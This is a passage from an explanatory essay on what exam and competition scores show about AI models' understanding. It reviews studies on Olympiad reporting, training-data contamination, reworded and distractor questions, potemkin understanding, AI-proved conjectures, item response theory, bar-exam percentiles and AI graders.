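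Tao used the contest as an illustration. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper, and may not talk to teammates or the team leader. Tao imagined giving the students several days, calculators and the internet instead. The leader would also rewrite the problems in a form they find easier, let them work together, and submit only the best solution. The students would still have written every proof, but a medal won this way would mean much less. Tao added that he would not comment on AI companies' self-reported competition results unless the companies had disclosed their methods beforehand.

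OpenAI had just announced such a result. Scientific American reported that the company's experimental model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35, the threshold for gold. These conditions mostly match the students', but the model may have drafted several solutions for each one it submitted. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* points out that models often generate several solutions and select the strongest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best paper. The Olympiad's president said that the organizers could not verify the companies' methods or whether people had helped.

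In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a standard way to state how autonomous an AI-assisted mathematical result was, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At level H, people produced the core mathematics and the AI's part was minor. At level C, people and the AI both contributed something essential. At level A, the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although people may have posed the question and written the paper. A separate scale, from 0 to 4, rates the importance of the result, so that readers don't mistake an exercise the AI solved autonomously for a breakthrough.

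The researchers also published "interaction cards", which list in order what people asked and what the AI returned, with links to the full prompts and outputs. According to one card, Aletheia outlined a proof, including its crucial ideas, and two mathematicians then worked out the details. The researchers classed the resulting paper as C.

These levels would suit exam answers. A solution to the ramp problem that was wrong until somebody mentioned friction would be a C, no matter how much of the algebra the model did. But a level doesn't show how many attempts went into an answer. Aletheia attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research problems, in two runs, working from the unaltered problem statements. Most of the experts consulted accepted four solutions from one run and five from the other. Taking the better result on each problem gives six. Google DeepMind published both runs, so readers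 can see the difference.

Reports of a model's successes should also include its failures. When the company tried Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, experts could grade 200 of its proposed solutions as right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Newer models would do better, but readers would still learn little from a list of 13 successes that left out the other 687 problems.

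An exam study is simpler than a research project in mathematics, and the essential facts would fit on a page:

1. The exact model and version, the date of the test, and any tools the model could use, such as web search.
2. Every prompt in full, including attached files, and which questions it accompanied.
3. When each prompt was written, and whether its author had seen the questions, the answers or the model's earlier mistakes.
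4. The number of attempts at each question, and the rule for choosing which one to mark.
5. Anything that a person edited, selected or discarded before marking.
6. Any questions left out, and why.
7. The score, grade and class rank for each run separately, including at least one unassisted run.

The last item would have caught the mismatched grade and rank in the McGill abstract.

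## Does a correct answer given without help show understanding?

Suppose a study has reported all of this, and a model that received only the voting-kiosk question correctly answers 25 minutes on its first try. A helper's knowledge can't explain that answer. But the model may have seen the question and its solution in training, or it may apply the same formula whenever a question mentions people waiting in line.

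A teacher with the same suspicion about a student would ask her a few more questions. Can she explain why voters wait 25 minutes for a kiosk that stands idle for ten minutes in every hour? Can she work out what happens if eleven voters arrive each hour instead of ten? The kiosk is then busy for 55 minutes in the hour, so the average wait is

$$5 \times \frac{11/12}{1/12} = 55 \text{ minutes},$$

more than double what it was. Can she find the mistake in the solution of a classmate who thinks that voters wait 50 minutes because the kiosk is busy for 50 minutes? If she can do all this, most teachers will say that she understands queues, and they won't ask what is going on in her head.

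A chatbot can now often pass the same interview. Researchers disagree about whether that would be enough.

### Is behaviour enough?

A 2022 survey asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the positions behind this split.

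Some researchers judge understanding by what a system can do, such as hold a conversation or score well on tests of reading and reasoning. Others object that people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, some users of a very simple chatbot called ELIZA believed it understood them.

Others say that a system that has only processed text has learned the form of language without its meaning. People know what "tickle" means because they have bodies, whereas a model can only connect the word to other words. How much this matters for an exam depends on the subject. It is a serious objection to the claim that a model answering nursing questions understands pain, but a weaker one in game theory, where students also learn what an equilibrium is from definitions, symbols and exercises.

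Mitchell and Krakauer emphasize how a system reaches its answers. On their account, people understand things through concepts, which are compact mental models of what causes what. In their example from astronomy, Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted where the planets would appear, but Newton explained their motion with one force, gravity. A language model might likewise use a huge number of statistical patterns to give the right answer without representing the cause. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the debate, notes that on accounts like this, a model without adequate internal representations of the world may lack understanding.

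Mitchell and Krakauer also allow that a model could have a form of understanding unlike ours. They ask whether it would still make sense to call its statistical patterns shortcuts if they eventually did everything that human concepts do.

A teacher does not have to choose between these views. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework that specifies the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations that somebody must give. "Understands queues" could then mean passing the interview above, for a student or a model. But the inner workings matter even to a teacher who cares only about behaviour, because they affect the answers to questions that were not on the exam. Ptolemy's system, for example, would not have helped anyone send a probe to Mars.

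BERT, an older language model, did nearly as well as people on a test that gave an argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the rights of a citizen for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice throughout the test. When they rewrote the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing, which could not have been known from its original score.

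### Questions that no model has seen

A model can answer correctly without understanding the material, most obviously when its training data contained the answer. Even a translation, a paraphrase or a practice question based on the original may be enough to contaminate the data. Developers seldom publish all their training data, so outsiders usually can't check. The safest remedy is to test the model on questions written after its training ended.

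Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, tested 24 models on the mathematics paper from South Korea's national university entrance exam. The authorities isolate the people who write the exam for about 40 days beforehand, without phones or other outside contact. When the authorities released the paper on the afternoon of the exam in November 2025, the researchers typed out all 46 questions and began testing within two hours.

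Models in the GPT-5 family scored 100 out of 100 under some combinations of language and question format. Three other models scored above 97, and gpt-oss-20B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 95.7. Luck can't explain such scores, because the questions either had five options or required a whole number from 0 to 999.

The models cannot have memorized the answers to these questions. But the exam has had the same structure since 2022, and models have probably seen many earlier questions on the same topics, so Pyeon and colleagues' claim that no model could have trained on similar problems is very unlikely to be true. Students also practise on past papers, and if practice teaches a student a method that works on a new paper, teachers count that as learning. The result is therefore good evidence that the models had methods that worked on new questions of a familiar kind. It is weaker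 evidence that the methods were sound, because the exam asks only for final answers, and a wrong argument can lead to the right number.

A new exam can test models on unseen questions only once, since later models may train on it. Researchers can keep the questions secret, but then readers have to trust that the questions are good. Researchers can also change existing questions.

### Changing the wording but not the answer

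The renamed Church numerals in the McGill course are an example of such a change, since the correct program stayed the same.

Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, used the method on a larger scale, giving 60 models 1,171 multiple-choice questions from sample exams for professional software testers. The exams and their answers are online, so they may well have been in the models' training data. Only two models, a version of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, passed all 30 exams.

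The researchers then selected questions that each of these models had answered correctly and changed them in six ways. They replaced words with synonyms, added one neutral sentence or several, reordered the options, added irrelevant options, or replaced every option with an irrelevant one and added "none of the above". A certified software tester checked that the changes had not altered the questions' meaning. GPT-5 got 482 of its 515 altered questions right (93.6%), and Gemini got 471 (91.5%). GPT-5 made 12 of its 33 mistakes when the correct answer was "none of the above". Gemini's mistakes were spread more evenly.

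Some of these losses may be due to chance. The researchers altered only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so chance could only lower the scores, whereas the retries at McGill tended to raise scores.

The high scores are also weaker evidence of understanding than they look, because the two models could have remembered many of the answers. Ul Haq and Cabot show that the models did not depend on the exact wording. But changing "which of the following statements is true" to "which of the given claims is true" would hardly confuse a student who had memorized the answer key, and that student would also notice if the right option were missing from the list.

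A more demanding method is to alter the question so that the correct answer changes too, for example by having eleven voters arrive instead of ten. A memorized answer is then wrong. But the new question may be harder, so a lower score may reflect the extra difficulty. Adding irrelevant material can mislead the model without changing the correct answer.

### One irrelevant passage

In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Piyush Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York at Albany, tested models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had one correct answer and came in two versions, one of which included a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. The passage was typically 37 words long, in a problem of about 226 words.

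Akimitsu keeps the problems private, but an invented one shows how such a passage could mislead. A monopolist can sell $Q$ units at a price of $P = 100 - Q$ dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. It makes the most profit by selling 40 units at $60 each. The problem also mentions that the firm spent $800 last year on a machine it cannot resell. The firm cannot recover that $800 by changing its price, so the answer is still $60. But a candidate who spreads the $800 over 40 units, adding $20 to the cost of each, will answer $70.

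Each of 38 models answered both versions of every problem five times with a request for a complete explanation and five times without one. Apart from that request, the prompt contained only the problem. The plan called for 45,600 answers, of which 45,402 could be scored.

Without the irrelevant passage, the 38 models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly on average, with scores ranging from 27.4% to 83.4%. With the passage, accuracy fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Scores fell for 37 of the models. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which is well within the range of chance.

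Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, but it did not noticeably reduce the damage. Nor did the ability to reason at length before answering, according to Akimitsu:

| Type of model | Models | Correct without the passage | Correct with it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons at length by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
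| Can do so, but did not here | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| Has no such mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The three groups lost similar amounts in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the loss as a share of each group's correct answers. The models that reasoned by default lost about one correct answer in six, while those without a reasoning mode lost nearly one in three. Even in percentage points, the study is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit from reasoning. Within the margin of error, the reasoning models could have lost up to 9 points less than the models without a reasoning mode, or up to 3 points more.

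The groups also contain different models, which differ in much more than whether they reason. A better test would run the same model with and without reasoning. Akimitsu left every model on its default settings, so 16 of them, including several versions of Claude, never used a reasoning mode that a student could have turned on.

When the models had to explain their answers, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9% when the passage was included. The share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. A confused student often contradicts herself or leaves a gap in her reasoning. The models' wrong solutions were usually coherent, so a teacher could not treat a fluent explanation as good evidence that the answer was right.

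The title comes from a separate part of the study, in which the models rated each problem's difficulty without solving it. They rated the problems with the added passage 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence. The ratings also measure perceived difficulty, which is not quite the same as confidence in an answer.

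There is stronger evidence that the passage lowered accuracy most on problems the models had rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter or so of problems rated easiest, compared with 6.1 points on those rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because a model's accuracy cannot fall on a problem it never solves. In the hardest group, 42% of model-problem pairs had no correct answers even without the passage, compared with 14% in the easiest group.

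The study has one author, and another language model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the answers. The grading is probably not a serious weakness, because a second model's grades matched Grok's on 97.6% of a sample, and the loss was larger, at 21 points, on the answers that a fixed rule could mark. The restricted access to the problems matters more. Outsiders can see them only by asking and agreeing not to publish them, so most readers cannot check whether every added passage was irrelevant. Models newer than those Akimitsu tested are now available and may be harder to mislead.

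The experiment does not quite separate recalling a familiar pattern from working out an answer, although Akimitsu thinks the irrelevant passage does this. The problems in their current form appear in no public source, so the models can't simply have remembered the answers to the 58.7% they got right. A candidate who works a problem out from scratch can also use a number that does not belong in it. The drop shows that the models' methods were easy to disrupt, but it does not show that the models had no methods.

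How much the disruption reveals about understanding of economics depends on the passage. Economics courses teach early on that a firm should ignore money it cannot get back, so a student who answered $70 would have failed to understand part of the syllabus. If the passage had been about the colour of the factory, the same mistake would look more like carelessness.

### Would students be misled too?

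Akimitsu did not give the problems to any students, so a 12-point loss could mean that models understand economics less well than students, or that long problems with irrelevant details are hard for everybody.

People make mistakes of this kind. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. In one, a bowl of soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right. When the soup is on the table instead, turning on the stove makes no difference and the soup cools, but people often answer incorrectly.

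People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Inattention does not seem to be the main reason for people's mistakes. When the researchers repeated questions that a second group of 70 people had got wrong, the participants tended to give the same wrong answers and even defended them.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely on pattern matching, so a model's sensitivity to details does not show that it reasons fundamentally differently from us. When they looked inside some of the models, they found that parts that responded to a question's specific content did more to produce human-like answers than parts that responded to its abstract structure. Nobody can run the same experiment on a person, so the claim about human reasoning rests on the similar pattern of mistakes. The most accurate models matched people's mistakes less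 closely than some weaker models did.

These were everyday questions, some of them slightly ambiguous, and the participants had not studied the topics in a course. A graduate student who has spent a year on microeconomics may be much better at ignoring irrelevant costs. An instructor could test this by randomly giving each version of a problem to half the class. We would learn a good deal about how the models' understanding differs from a student's if the students lost only two points, but little if they lost 12, as the models did.

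### Defining a haiku and writing one

Researchers can also look for missing understanding by asking about one concept in several ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use concepts they had just defined correctly. The title refers to the story of Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin by explaining why short exams work for people. A student who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in her own haikus. Because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, a few good questions can detect every misunderstanding. Their term for such a set of questions is "keystone".

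To put this formally, let $f(x)$ be 1 if somebody treats $x$ as a correct use of the concept and 0 if not, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might have,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every exam question about the concept correctly but still misunderstands it in a way that no person who answered them all correctly could.

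An exam written for people fails to test a model's understanding only if the model has a misunderstanding that the questions don't detect. The paper's abstract sets a stricter condition than necessary when it says that these exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Suppose a model defines a haiku as a poem that must mention a frog. Students are unlikely to make that mistake, but an exam that asks for the definition would still catch it.

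The researchers looked for such misunderstandings using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked seven models to define each concept, decide whether examples fitted it, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For correctly defined concepts, the paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then recognized the mistake.

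The figure of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for random guessing, which is wrong half the time.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this doubling and halves all three figures, to 28%, 20% and 20%. Only the first correction appears to be right. The paper's note on the results mentions doubling only for classification, and its margins of error fit that. GPT-4o produced one example for each concept, about 30 in all, and had a reported failure rate of 0.38. If that is the ordinary error rate, its standard error should be

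$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{30}} \approx 0.09,$$

which is the published value. If the researchers had doubled a rate of 0.19, the standard error would be about 0.14. The models therefore seem to have failed at 40% of the producing and editing tasks, twice as often as the post says.

The post's other objections are stronger. Students do memorize definitions without being able to use them, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this by simulating a stricter test, which a model passed only if it also classified several examples correctly. Passing the stricter test predicted the model's other answers only modestly better.

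They did not give the tasks to people, though, and the post's author asks for a human baseline. The paper needs one to support its claim that no human would combine such right and wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan describe earlier research by Lupyan in which some people who could correctly state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones still mistook 798 for an odd number. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, which seems likely, but nobody knows by how much.

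In another test, the models wrote new questions about a topic, answered them, and marked their own answers. In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer when marking it. Across the models, the mark differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also fail to notice a wrong answer. But their count includes cases where a model makes a slip and then catches it, and a student who finds an arithmetic slip while checking her work has not shown that she misunderstands the concept.

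When the researchers asked models whether an example they had just written fitted the concept, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. All these models are old, so the results cannot show how often current ones misapply a concept they have defined. But the results do give teachers a reason not to accept a definition as evidence that a model can use the concept.

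### Proofs of problems that were open

Despite these failures, models can do more than rearrange what they have read. In 2026, models proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. They can't have found those proofs in their training data, and no helper could have steered them towards a solution that the helper already knew.

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 had helped him with a proof in quantum complexity theory. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model's first suggestion was wrong, and Aaronson explained to it how he knew. The model produced something useful after several rounds of this, with an expert's help in finding the errors.

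By August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026). One problem concerned how the chance of winning a quantum game falls when the players must win many copies of it at once. Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he spent a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student.

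In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

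If we judge understanding by behaviour, it is hard to ask for stronger evidence than such a proof. Finding it means applying old ideas to a new case and rejecting arguments that don't work, which is much of what the teacher was looking for in her interview. Someone who thinks understanding needs bodily experience can still object, but would have to explain what experience adds to a proof about high-dimensional waves.

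The proofs are less decisive for those who care about how a system reaches its answers, since a correct proof does not show the process that produced it. Some of that process can be inspected. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, points out that one can follow the path an OpenAI model took to an earlier breakthrough by reading its chain of thought, the working it wrote out before its answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model which imitates the steps of human reasoning is itself reasoning, because the steps can produce new information. Proofs fit this argument well, because an imitation of a proof is itself a proof if every step is valid.

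A computer check also covers only the statement that was checked. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, reports that the people handling OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, released its Lean code and a validation. The post criticizes them for releasing nothing to support a broader statement about the Standard Model in the company's press release. As with an exam, people can be sure of the result and still disagree about what it establishes.

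The proofs are also weak evidence of how reliably a model answers ordinary questions. As with the eight prompts at EPFL, the chance of at least one right answer rises with every attempt, and here a checker can pick it out. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has about a 99.3% chance of at least one proof in 500. The model did find that proof, and it is as good as one from the first attempt. But a student who asks the same model once, with no way to check the answer, has a 1% chance of getting a correct proof. The companies' internal models may also be stronger than any she can use.

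An exam problem in economics or engineering often begins with a description, and the candidate has to decide which facts matter and which theory applies. Akimitsu's irrelevant passages interfered with that step. Formal proofs in Lean don't pose this difficulty, because somebody has already stated exactly what the model must prove. A model could therefore prove a theorem that specialists had failed to prove for decades and still wrongly answer that a monopolist should charge $70, because it counted the cost of a machine bought last year, which shouldn't affect the price.

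## Do exam questions and marking schemes work the same way for models as for students?

An exam covers only some of a course's topics, and examiners assume that students who do well on those would do well on most of the others. If this is less true of models, a model's mark is weaker evidence about the topics the exam left out.

### One scale for everybody

Testing specialists describe this regularity with item response theory, in which an item is a single question. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

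$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 88% if ability is 2 units higher and falls to 12% if it is 2 units lower. More elaborate versions of the model also account for lucky guesses and for some questions separating strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others.

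*Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical overview, points out that once specialists know accurately how difficult each question is, they can estimate a person's ability from only some of the questions. This works only if the difficulties apply to every test taker, so that the same questions are harder for everyone.

Suppose a chemistry exam has ten questions, whose difficulties come from the answers of past students. A student and a chatbot both score 70%:

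| Questions | Difficulty | Expected success rate at this ability | Student | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on reading diagrams of particles | −2 | 96% | 3 right | 0 right |
| 4 on balancing equations | 0 | 78% | 4 right | 4 right |
| 3 on repeated dilutions | 2 | 33% | 0 right | 3 right |

The Rasch model gives both of them an ability of about 1.28, because its estimate depends only on how many answers are right. But the student's pattern is far more likely under the model than the chatbot's. The ratio of the two probabilities depends on the difficulties of the questions that each got wrong:

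$$e^{(2+2+2) - (-2-2-2)} = e^{12} \approx 160{,}000.$$

If next year's paper replaces the dilution questions with three more on diagrams, the student will probably get nearly full marks and the chatbot about 40%, a gap that nobody could have predicted from their two scores of 70%.

Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of the same overall ability. For example, a wordy maths problem can be harder for weak readers than for strong readers who are equally good at maths. A gap in average marks on one question is not enough to show this, since a group that is better at the whole subject will do better on most questions.

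### Diagrams, dilutions and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues looked for questions on which chatbots and students perform differently in a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. They gave the test 20 times to each of six chatbots, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. For each question, they used the test taker's score on the other questions to predict whether the answer would be correct, then checked whether knowing that the test taker was a chatbot improved the prediction.

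The students and chatbots had similar overall averages, about 71% and 76%. But on a question that involved interpreting a diagram of a solution, 92% of the students were right and only 48% of the chatbot answers were. On a question about a series of changes to a solution's concentration, the students got 43% and the chatbots 92%.

Two chemistry experts examined the questions the analysis had picked out. Chatbots did worse than equally able students on incomplete diagrams, subtle wording and some long calculations. They did better on a question designed to catch students who think table salt consists of atoms. Examiners often base wrong options on such misconceptions, and those options may do little to test a model that makes different mistakes.

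To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. Their preferred method raised none on a second test, a university entrance exam, but repeatedly flagged a few chemistry questions that had little connection with the rest of the test. They recommend leaving such questions out. A remaining weakness is that twenty runs of one chatbot are more like one student taking the test twenty times than like twenty students. The pooled results also mix older models with newer ones that scored much higher, so they may not describe any current chatbot well.

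An examiner can also look for unusual test takers instead of unusual questions. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) uses statistics that measure how far a set of answers departs from the expected order of difficulty. The simplest counts the pairs of questions in which someone got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. In the invented exam above, the student has no such pairs and the chatbot has $3 \times 7 = 21$, the most possible for anyone who scores seven out of ten.

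ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had significantly higher values than students on both tests in that study, and they also differed from one another. When chatbots made up a quarter of the test takers instead of 5%, most of the differences from students were no longer significant. One reason is that the chatbots' answers then helped determine which questions counted as difficult. Another may be the smaller sample, since the researchers reached a quarter by cutting the number of students from 380 to 60. The method can't prove that a particular student cheated, because a learning disability, for example, can also produce an unusual pattern.

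### Questions that are hard only for people

The chatbot in the invented exam failed questions that most students found easy. This seems to be rare when the questions are mostly text. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, an American college admission test. Of the third of questions that were easiest for people, at most 1.3% on any test were answered wrongly by more than half of the models.

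Questions that people found hard were often easy for models. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models, compared with 32% for SAT maths. A medical student who can answer the hardest third of the paper has probably mastered the rest of the course, but for a model those questions may be no harder than any others.

Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it was. They compared the models' rankings with the real ones using a correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.28. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.44, while GPT-5 scored only 0.34. Telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. A chatbot's predictions of which questions a class will find difficult are therefore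 not very reliable, although newer models may have improved.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, asked whether models could replace the people who try out new exam questions. This would work only if questions that are harder for people are also harder for models. They tested 18 models that anyone can download and compared the probability each gave to the right option with the share of people who chose it. The correlations were highest, from 0.32 to 0.56, on a set of English reading questions. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, certain models were more confident when the question was harder for the children.

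The researchers adjusted each model's confidence using the same human answers they compared it with, so these results are a best case for the models they tested. But the models had to reply with a single letter without working anything out first, which may have made them less like students than a reasoning model would be.

Algebra gave much better results. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, estimated the properties of college algebra questions from models' answers, and the estimates from GPT-3.5 correlated above 0.8 with those from students. One possible reason is that a longer solution gives both students and models more chances to make a mistake. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites supporting research by Hoyl, in which features such as the number of steps in a model's solution helped predict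 how hard people found new maths questions. A history question, by contrast, may be hard for children because they haven't been taught the topic yet, which makes no difference to a model.

Comparisons like these become less informative as models approach full marks. Over 90% of the models in the study by Li and colleagues could answer three quarters of the medical questions, which left little variation to compare with the human results. In the Rasch model, full marks also put no upper limit on ability, because a higher ability $\theta$ always makes full marks more likely. An exam that distinguishes well between students may not distinguish between two strong models.

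### One bar exam score, four percentiles

A percentile or class rank compares a score with those of a particular group, and changing the group can change it a great deal. OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated GPT-4's 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took the reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with four groups:

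| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. Comparing GPT-4 with them therefore made its score look unusually good.

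The last row shows how much the choice of group matters. The usual pass mark is 270, and Martínez estimated that 31% of first-time candidates score below it, while 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who passed, the share that GPT-4 beat is therefore

$$\frac{62 - 31}{100 - 31} \approx 45\%.$$

The abstract gives 48%, but this calculation and the paper's results support 45%. The bottom two rows are estimates, because the examiners publish no official percentiles and Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve.

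A modest change in marks can move a candidate past many others near the middle of a bell curve. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which put it at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it answered 79.5% correctly and reached the 87th percentile.

The overall figure, the 62nd percentile, also hides the gap between the two halves of the exam. GPT-4 was at the 79th percentile on multiple choice and the 42nd on essays. The essay figure is doubtful too. The graders did not report using an official marking scheme. They compared GPT-4's essays with good sample answers from Maryland whose marks were unpublished, and they initially knew which essays were GPT-4's.

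### Marking without knowing who wrote the answers

For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) copied ChatGPT's answers onto an exam paper by hand and put it among those of about 200 students at the University of Tübingen. The teaching assistants marked it without knowing about the experiment. ChatGPT got 20.5 out of 40, just above the pass mark of 20, while the students averaged about 24. An assistant had given ChatGPT half a mark too many by missing a partial mistake.

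ChatGPT did very well on a dynamic programming question that many students found difficult. It did badly on questions about how standard algorithms work, which were among the easiest for students. Bordt and von Luxburg declined to conclude that ChatGPT understood computer science, because its training data probably included similar exercises with solutions.

The next year, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) ran a larger blind test at the University of Reading, reported in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They submitted unedited GPT-4 answers to online exams in five undergraduate psychology modules, where the AI scripts made up about 5% of the total. Some exams required answers of up to 200 words, and others a 1,500-word essay. Markers failed to detect 94% of the AI scripts, and graded them on average half a grade boundary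 higher than the students' scripts.

On a given module, the AI scripts had an 83.4% chance of outscoring a random group of the same number of student scripts. A single AI script would probably have a lower chance of outscoring a single student script, because individual marks vary more than group averages. Students took these exams at home without supervision, so some may have used chatbots too.

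The results show that GPT-4's answers could earn good marks under ordinary conditions, but it is harder to tell what the marks were for. Markers may give credit for clear structure, correct terminology and a confident argument. A student who produces all three on a difficult topic has usually done the reading, so they are reasonable evidence of a student's knowledge. But a chatbot can produce them on almost any topic, even when it gets the content wrong. A marking criterion can therefore favour one group, just as a question can. For example, if a student and a chatbot make the same mistake in the same argument, the chatbot may still get more marks for clear structure.

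The physicists at Durham had five experienced markers grade 55 sets of short essays on the history and philosophy of physics, some written by students and some by AI. Yeadon and colleagues report that the average marks were almost identical, at 66.2 and 66.4 out of 100. But the markers barely agreed about which essays were better. The average correlation between two markers' rankings was only 0.054, so the similar averages are poor evidence that the AI essays were as good. Some of the disagreement may be because the essays were similar in quality and therefore hard to rank.

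### When an AI does the marking

Many studies of chatbots on exams use a language model as the marker, as researchers did at EPFL and MIT. To find out when this works, Yeadon and colleagues compared people's marks with those of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only three of the models could read images, so only those three marked the plots. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations between a model's ranking of the answers and the people's ranking:

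| Work marked | What the AI grader received | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| University physics exam answers | No solution | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook physics answers | No solution | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| School and textbook physics answers | Correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| School and textbook physics answers | False solution | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Scientific plots | Scoring scale and notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |
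| Essays | No marking guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Essays | Guidance and marked examples | −0.02 to 0.11 |

AI graders did well when there was a definite answer or a visible standard, such as labelled axes on a plot. On essays, their rankings were almost unrelated to those of human markers, but the human markers disagreed so much among themselves that no grader could have agreed closely with them.

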